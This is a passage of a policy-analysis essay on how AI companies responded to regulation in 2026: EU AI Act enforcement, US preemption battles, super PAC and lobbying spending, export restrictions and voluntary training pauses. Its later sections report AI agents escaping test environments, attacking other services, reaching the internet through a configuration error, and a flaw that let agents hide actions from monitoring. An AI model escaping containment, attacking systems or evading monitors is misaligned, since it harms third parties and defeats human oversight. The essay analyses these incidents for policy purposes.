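Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023, and the Code requires something similar. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code. This alignment could mean that OpenAI changed its practices to fit the Code or that the experts based the Code on practices like OpenAI's. If a company already ran every test that the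 Code requires, signing required almost no changes at the time.

A company's signature is better evidence that it will accept regulation when the Code requires something new of it. In 2024 Anthropic asked California for 15 days to report incidents. A year later it accepted much shorter deadlines for at least some incidents by signing the European Code, which allows five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches and two days to report the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure.

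The Code could also become more demanding without anyone rewriting it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for companies to adopt "at least the state of the art" in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. If Google developed a much better test for dangerous capabilities, the other signatories might have to use it. This would burden the companies with the best safety research least, so Anthropic's signature fits the theory that companies support rules that burden their rivals more. xAI's signature on the safety chapter may be stronger evidence of acceptance than Anthropic's, because xAI had published much less about its safety work and so probably had more to change.

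### What the Omnibus delayed

Once the Act was law, much of the lobbying shifted to when its rules would apply. In July 2025, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Mistral's, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. That November, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which became law in July 2026.

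| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Enforcement against developers of new general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | No change |

The campaign for delay won 16 months for one group of high-risk systems and a year for the other, but nothing on the rules that matter most to AGI companies. These companies gained indirectly, because customers who build hiring or credit tools on their models have longer to prepare. The delay is weak evidence of what AGI companies wanted or achieved, because manufacturers, banks and employers had more at stake in the high-risk rules, and the technical standards needed for compliance were late.

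The Act had already given developers time. Its rules on general-purpose models applied to new models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, and it cannot enforce them against older models until August 2027. The 2027 date matters little to companies that replace their best models every few months.

Not every change favored the industry. From December 2, 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. On liability, however, the EU shelved a separate plan that would have made it easier to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, blamed this decision for "legislative gaps", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

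### The first enforcement

Before August 2026 the AI Office depended on the companies' goodwill, and some cooperated more than others. That spring OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic was under pressure to let European officials examine its Mythos model, but it declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic later offered ENISA access, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* notes. ENISA still waited months to test Mythos, partly because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad.

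The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The duty to publish these summaries had applied to new models for a year, but many developers did not appear to have met it. The Commission did not name the companies, so they may not include any of the five AGI companies.

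OpenAI and Anthropic attracted closer attention because their AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organizations during the summer. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they had answered earlier questions and filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission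 had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, so a missing report does not necessarily mean that a company hid something.

On this evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic are obeying the procedural parts of the Act. Answering questions is a small burden compared with a possible fine of 3% of sales. It is much less clear whether they meet the harder duty to reduce systemic risk, because the AI Office has trouble checking. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with just over 40 in its safety unit. According to an open letter summarized by Uuk, the most demanding duties rely too heavily on what companies declare about themselves. A company has less reason to fight a rule openly if it expects nobody to verify its answers.

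### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The summer's incidents happened during testing, and the Act contains exemptions for research and development. Some lawyers conclude that the regulator has no authority over testing. Benifei and his three colleagues also say that the Act does not apply to testing, but they consider this a flaw that lawmakers should fix.

The Commission disagrees. One official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing itself, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who argue that a company might also have breached its duties by assessing the risks of its internal research badly.

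The answer matters especially for AGI companies that use unreleased models in their own research. A broad reading of the Act would let the Commission examine that work after a model escaped, but not necessarily before.

In December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Proceedings could provoke the US government, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The companies might therefore benefit from US pressure on the EU that they did not request.

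Formal proceedings would force OpenAI and Anthropic to accept the Commission's reading of the Act or contest it. The scope of the research exemption is disputed, so a legal challenge would not necessarily be evasion. It would be stronger evidence of resistance if a company that has publicly asked for limits on internal research argued in court that the Act does not cover such research.

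## Federal preemption and campaign money in the United States

The EU's AI Act gives developers one law for 27 countries. In the United States, they face a growing number of state laws, and much of the technology industry wants Congress to override these with a single national law. OpenAI thinks only the federal government should regulate AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company could ask for a national law because it would rather follow one strict law than many different ones, or because it wants the state laws gone and expects Congress to replace them with little regulation.

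### Would one national law mean less regulation?

The argument for a national law is mainly about cost. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the trade association CCIA reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some state rules conflict. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, pointed to laws that require online services to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do so, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He thought small businesses would suffer most and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult.

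CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much state laws slow adoption, and it is weak evidence of the cost of complying with several laws at once.

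That cost is probably modest for frontier developers, because few of the 131 laws concern frontier models, and those that do are very similar.

The case against preemption depends on what replaces the state laws. Suppose Congress considers a 7-day national deadline for reporting safety incidents. The table shows the deadline a developer would face in each place.

| What Congress does | California | New York | A state with no law |
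|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 days | 72 hours | None |
| Bars state rules and sets no deadline | None | None | None |
| Sets 7 days and overrides every state deadline | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Sets 7 days and lets stricter state deadlines stand | 7 days | 72 hours | 7 days |

Congress could also make the rule uniform without weakening it anywhere by setting the national deadline at 72 hours. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued on the same panel as Schruers that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. A company that wants only consistency should be content with such a law, unless the strictest state's rule is badly designed. If it asks for one law but opposes the 72-hour deadline, it probably wants less regulation as well.

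States usually act before Congress does, so a federal law that overrides them also limits how quickly anyone can respond to a new danger. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers could reply that if states may always go further, companies will again face inconsistent rules.

### From a ten-year moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

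Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that AI companies receive regulatory relief in return for collaborating with the government. As described, the proposal is hard to read as a request for a strict national law.

A few months later, Congress considered giving the industry much more. A clause in a large budget bill would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any rule aimed specifically at AI. Senate Republicans rewrote it as a condition of federal broadband money because the special procedure for budget bills excludes non-budget subjects, according to Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. The clause fits the second row of the table because it would have suspended state rules without creating national ones.

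Amodei opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay in June 2025. He wanted the White House and Congress to write a national transparency standard, with state laws filling the gap until then as long as they were not "overly prescriptive or burdensome". *Reason* replied that fifty state laws would be burdensome even if Amodei hoped otherwise. It also quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who said that leading state proposals included audits, liability and even criminal penalties. He thought the real choice was between those proposals and a national law that required only transparency.

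Chilson was right that some states wanted far more than transparency, as California's SB 1047 had shown. But the moratorium did not include the national transparency law he preferred. If senators had passed the moratorium, they would have had to write that law later, when the companies would have had much less reason to help them.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Amodei's opposition to the moratorium is good evidence that Anthropic did not want to remove rules altogether, since the moratorium would have benefited the company. But the company gave up little, because no state had yet enacted a law on frontier models.

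President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money. Butler called the order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs" and argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

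The administration also pressured states directly. In February 2026, the White House told a Utah senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters do not seem to have held the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator by more than two to one in the Republican primary in June.

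In Colorado, the AGI company xAI and the Justice Department each sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. A lawsuit is one of the stronger forms of resistance, and Musk's support for SB 1047 in 2024 had given no reason to expect one from his company. But the Colorado law did not restrict building more capable models, so the suit shows little about how xAI would respond to a law that did.

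The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, the draft Great American AI Act proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its sponsors were Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In reply, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" a three-year freeze in court.

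Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the original text, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover much the same subjects. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI.

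After the November elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, as in the last row of the table. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Supporting this version would show much more willingness to accept regulation than supporting the July text, because a company would gain little relief from state laws and accept new duties on work it considers central to its future.

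### Leading the Future and its donors

The industry also tried to influence who would write the national law. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and nonprofits. It started with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. The network says it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and an affiliated nonprofit runs ads for a national standard in place of state rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

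Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry set up. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections and won almost all the races they entered. They supported candidates who favored crypto and attacked those who did not, often with ads that never mentioned crypto. Josh Vlasto, who helped found Leading the Future, had been Fairshake's spokesman.

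Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50 million, according to federal election records examined by Reuters. The Los Angeles Times had earlier tied $100 million to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, presumably the same one, and the higher figure may include money donors had only promised. The Leading the Future network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

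The Brockmans had promised another $25 million, but the *New York Times* reported at the end of September 2026 that they would not pay it (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to make the second gift and that the matter had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely 2026), which drew on internal messages, credited the staff with the reversal. Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from it a few weeks later.

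Leading the Future eventually announced commitments of $140 million. That is more than the $100 million campaign in the earlier example of a $1 trillion firm, and many times what any AGI company reports spending on lobbying in a year. Lobbying filings alone therefore leave out most of the industry's political effort.

### Public First and Anthropic

Public First, a rival network, began a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. It supports tighter rules and opposes federal laws that would override state laws. Anthropic gave an associated group $20 million in February 2026, and its donations had reached at least $40 million by October, according to Reuters. That is about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

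Anthropic's gifts to Public First are public, but other donors have given it millions of dollars without revealing their names. Nobody outside the network can tell how much of that money came from Anthropic's employees, its investors or people with no connection to the company. This makes it harder to judge whose interests Public First serves, and the criticism applies even though the group campaigns for transparency.

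Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the associated nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The condition restricts election spending less than it appears to, because a network with $40 million from Anthropic for staff and policy campaigns can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

### OpenAI's own political spending

In February 2026, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told employees that the company would not give to political action committees or to social-welfare nonprofits, which can campaign without naming their donors. He told CNN that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending (Hadas Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). OpenAI has since described the Brockmans' gift to the super PAC Leading the Future as personal.

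OpenAI does have some connection to Leading the Future. Lehane took part in early conversations about the need to shape AI policy in the industry's favor, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Transformer. He had previously been behind much of the political work of Coinbase, a major donor to Fairshake. His involvement makes it harder to dismiss Leading the Future as one executive's private project, but it does not show that OpenAI directed the group.

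OpenAI did fund a campaign that it could control. After California's governor vetoed a chatbot child-safety bill in October 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure to enact its protections. OpenAI proposed a competing measure, then agreed on a compromise with Common Sense. Several other groups complained that the compromise would shield AI companies from liability. The sponsors put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature instead, with the help of a new political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. As of April 2026, OpenAI was the committee's only funder and had pledged $10 million.

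Some child safety organizations said they did not know how deeply OpenAI was involved when the coalition asked for their support, and at least two withdrew after they found out. The coalition's stated priorities were vague and fairly uncontroversial, so its existence does not prove that OpenAI wanted weak rules. But OpenAI had responded to a strict proposal by writing a rival one, which is a form of resistance, and then worked through a group whose name did not reveal its funder. Lehane's reason for avoiding political committees still makes sense, because a sole funder keeps control. His statement that OpenAI does not contribute to them is now accurate only if he meant committees that support candidates.

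### Record lobbying

Lobbying has also grown quickly. Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record quarter that totaled nearly $6 million. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the total at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap between the two totals to different accounting methods, since Nvidia reports under a tax rule and the other two under the lobbying law.

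OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Their third-quarter filings total $3.64 million, 15% more. They still spend less than older technology companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (UA.News) reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021.

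Much of the lobbying on AI comes from companies that do not build frontier models. In *Generative Influence*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched five years of lobbying disclosures and found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI in 2025, 26% of all federal lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce used the most (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbying relationships. The counts include anyone who mentioned AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles at least once, so many of these lobbyists spent most of their time on other subjects.

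Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He was right about the imbalance in the number of corporate lobbyists, but he overstated his case, because Anthropic alone gave $40 million to the side that favors regulation.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks mostly avoided each other's races, but they fought directly over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and one of the main sponsors of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. Sledge puts their combined spending lower, at $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of everything the networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, in June 2026.

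Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores's character instead of raising the group's objections to the RAISE Act. They pointed out that Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive later convicted of fraud, had supported him in 2022. One advertisement asked whether Bores was the right person to shape AI safety for children. The group evidently expected voters to care about AI safety, even though it wanted to defeat a candidate who had helped write a safety law.

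The result is weak evidence that money defeats candidates who support regulation, because Bores's side had almost twice as much money and lost. He also faced well-known rivals, including a member of the Kennedy family. Still, a legislator considering a similar bill could see that Bores's bill had brought $8 million in attacks on him. It is less clear whether the $15 million in support would reassure that legislator, since Bores lost anyway.

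The race also did some damage to Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that the race mobilized AI safety advocates and led OpenAI employees to press Brockman to stop donating. The largest donors to Dream NYC, a separate super PAC that spent more than $1.7 million to support Bores, were an employee of Anthropic and an employee of its rival OpenAI who both work on AI safety, according to the Los Angeles Times.

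### The elections of November 2026

Both networks could claim success in November, depending on how they counted. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, 85% against 59%, but it had put much of its money into safe seats.

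A high success rate is very weak evidence of a group's influence on elections. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 25% chance, it can expect about 41 of the 48 to win even if its money makes no difference. About 39 of those winners would be favorites and 2 would be long shots. Fairshake had a similar record. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the likely winner but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

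The AI networks largely withdrew from close contests after the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. Leading the Future had $34 million in hand around then. Campaign finance observers thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. The network said it focused on primaries because money does more there to make candidates known and influence their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

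When Leading the Future did take risks, it mostly lost. Its most expensive defeat was in heavily Republican South Carolina, where it supported Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. It also supported Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, Republicans who won their primaries and then lost in November.

Published totals differ because outlets count different committees, dates and kinds of spending.

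| Spending | Figure | Whose count |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, whole campaign | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future, primaries only | $27.4 million | TechCrunch, relayed by UA.News |
| Public First, whole campaign | More than $63 million | Public First, relayed by NDTV Profit |
| Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| Support for Graham from Leading the Future | More than $4.1 million | NDTV Profit |
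| Support for Graham, including a linked committee | $4.8 million | TechCrunch, relayed by UA.News |
| Fairshake, whole campaign | $166 million | NDTV Profit |
| Fairshake, whole campaign | $154.5 million | White |

Totals that combine crypto and AI money can mislead. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side with crypto or AI money lost nine of twelve competitive races. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides, but about $64 million of that was crypto money in one Ohio Senate race, so the total is weak evidence about AI companies. White also counted Public First's victories as wins for the industry, which Public First's rivals would have disputed.

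Two of Public First's winners had helped write state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's 2024 law, defeated a sitting Republican. They know far more about AI regulation than most new members of Congress, and neither owes his seat to Leading the Future.

Some of the politicians Leading the Future supported may not give it what it wants. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for national "guardrails" to make sure AI develops carefully. Even so, a donor with access to lawmakers can ask for small changes to a bill that few voters would notice.

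Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Voters were inclined to support regulation, and two-thirds said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. The AI networks probably had little effect on the overall result, since Democrats won across the country and many of Leading the Future's losing candidates were Republicans.

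Even with their new majorities, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass most bills, because overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made this point after the election and recommended a "broad coalition". Since 41 senators can block most bills, the industry can lose most of the close elections and still stop a law. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, which is 31 and 11 more than Democrats have.

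States have fewer such obstacles. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more states. If those states pass stricter laws, the companies will have more reason to want preemption, but a Democratic Congress will have less reason to offer it without a strong national standard.

### What the donations show about the companies

Donations by investors are weak evidence of what any particular company wants. Conway owned stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic when he helped launch Leading the Future. Treating his money as evidence of what those companies wanted would put Anthropic on both sides of the same campaign.

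Brockman's gift is better evidence, because he helps run OpenAI and signed the White House accord on its behalf. It shows at least that one of the company's most powerful leaders was willing to give $25 million to a group that campaigned against a sponsor of a law OpenAI said it supported. From outside, a company that quietly resisted regulation through its executives' donations could look much like one whose leaders and staff were divided. The employees' success in stopping the second payment suggests that OpenAI is divided. OpenAI has supported audits in Illinois and called for mandatory national rules, so Brockman's donation should not outweigh everything the company has done in its own name.

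Anthropic's spending counts against the simple prediction that companies dependent on AGI will resist regulation that interferes with their business. The company paid a large sum to help defend state laws that apply to its own models, when the president, much of its industry and some of its own investors wanted to override them. It could have stayed silent and benefited if preemption had passed.

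The same spending also fits the theory that companies try to shape the rules, because the state laws on frontier models resemble Anthropic's existing practices. Public First gives Anthropic's preferred approach an advantage in Congress over both weaker and stricter alternatives. Public First's support for Rutinel fits this theory less well, because the Colorado law was not modeled on Anthropic's safety policy. However, most of that law's duties fell on businesses that use AI.

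Both explanations could be true, since Anthropic can want real rules and also want them to look like its own. A better test would be whether Public First supports a candidate who promises to give regulators power over training, or a bill such as Trahan's revised one, which includes audits of AI systems that help build their successors. If Public First spent heavily to help pass rules that would delay Anthropic's next model, that spending would be much harder to explain as an attempt to shape regulation in the company's favor.

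## What the companies did when their own models were held back

In 2026 the US government restricted some of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic and OpenAI each chose to hold back others. A company that pauses voluntarily decides what stops, for how long, and who may check, none of which it decides under a government order.

### The export restrictions and the Pentagon dispute

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, one of them Fable. Anthropic shut both down for all its customers, including those in the United States. Export controls normally limit what foreigners may receive, but a complete shutdown may have been the only safe way to comply. An online service cannot easily tell the nationality of all its users, and American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

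For Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, the shutdown had an effect close to that of a blocking rule. While it lasted, Anthropic could not sell either model to anyone, any customer could see that it was complying, and the government decided when the restrictions would end. The department later lifted them. By the autumn Anthropic had released updates to both models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

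Anthropic's compliance is still only modest evidence that it would accept such a rule. Violating export controls can be a crime, and getting caught would have badly hurt a company about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could perhaps have looked for a narrow reading of the order that let it keep most of its American customers, but it did not.

The order also differed from a general rule. Developers can plan for a general rule because it sets a standard in advance, and they know it also applies to competitors that meet the same criteria. The Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's products while OpenAI and Google went on selling theirs. In the earlier game between two companies, this put Anthropic in the position of the company that goes slow while its rival goes fast, which gets the lowest score. Anthropic could have strongly disliked this order and still wanted a law that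 covered everyone.

Anthropic fought a different government action in court. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors' use of its products. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

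Anthropic's lawsuit was a form of resistance, but it is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a safety law. The Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for placing limits on its model, and the company remained free to train more capable models and sell them elsewhere. Like the export restrictions, the designation put no burden on competitors. The case does show that Anthropic will sue the government when it objects strongly enough, so it might challenge future orders too.

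### The pledge that Anthropic removed

In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy without its best-known promise of restraint. In the 2023 version, the company had committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Its main reason for dropping the commitment was that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on, and the world might end up less safe. The company said it would still consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors, and it promised regular reports on risk.

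This is the same reasoning as in the two-company game, and it is serious, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By the time it withdrew the promise, its models were far more capable and a pause would have cost it far more.

If the same commitment had been law, Anthropic would have had to obey it until legislators changed it. The episode is therefore strong evidence that voluntary pledges cannot replace legislation. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would fight a law requiring pauses, because the reason Anthropic gave for dropping the pledge would not apply if the law also covered its rivals.

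Anthropic also keeps its own policy separate from the one it wrote to satisfy California's SB 53. Zvi takes this as a sign that the company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". A more innocent explanation is that even a careful company has reason to promise less in the policy it can be fined for breaking. Either way, California can enforce only the SB 53 policy.

### The pauses of August to November

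OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on new models in the second half of 2026. The table lists the main cases. In each one, the company itself decided when to start holding back and when to stop.

| What the company held back | Length | Who outside the company could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training, including its largest planned runs | Two weeks in August for some work, longer for the largest runs | Nobody directly |
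| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending October 1 | Nobody directly |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended from September 28 | Any customer |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Any customer |
| Anthropic: first stage of training its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Evaluators inside the company, if it lets them see |
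| Anthropic: use of a new frontier model in research on later ones | 14 days after training | Evaluators inside the company, if it lets them see |

OpenAI paused training in August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face and hacked four other services in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while the largest planned runs in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results, stayed on hold. OpenAI said a significant number of jobs involving its Astra model would also remain paused until they met a stricter security standard. It restarted its largest run on August 28.

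The safeguards OpenAI introduced with the pause place a continuing burden on the company. If its monitors detect a possible breach, staff must stop the activity unless they can rule the breach out within 30 minutes, according to TechSpot. Sam Altman warned that the safeguards would take meaningful amounts of computing power, which the company could otherwise use for training or sell to customers.

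In September, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training again. This time it had teams of AI agents attack its defenses. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming training, OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used. The pause exposed real weaknesses, so it was more than a public relations exercise.

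Outsiders had little chance to judge whether OpenAI restarted too soon. Training resumed on October 1, but OpenAI did not announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier review had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

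OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Withholding a finished model is expensive because the company gives up sales after paying to train it. It is also easy to verify because customers know whether they can use the model. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, since a model that takes unauthorized actions can damage customers' systems, bring lawsuits and put off other buyers. OpenAI might have withheld such a model even if no government had been considering regulation.

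### Anthropic's delay until January

Amodei made Anthropic's delay public on November 30 in his second essay on pacing AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, correctly separated two measures. Anthropic had moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. Some reports instead treated the delay as a decision to hold back a finished model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks.

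The pause in releases has no fixed end date. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models and that the pause had delayed some launches. In a third case, Anthropic restricted its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei described the delays to release and internal use as "costly".

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay in training did not follow a particular accident, according to Amodei. That makes it somewhat better evidence of willingness to slow down, because a company that has just had an accident may have no choice but to stop. Anthropic also went further than its February policy seems to require. The policy kept the option of delaying when Anthropic held a significant lead, yet Amodei defended the six-week delay as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more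 than a few months apart.

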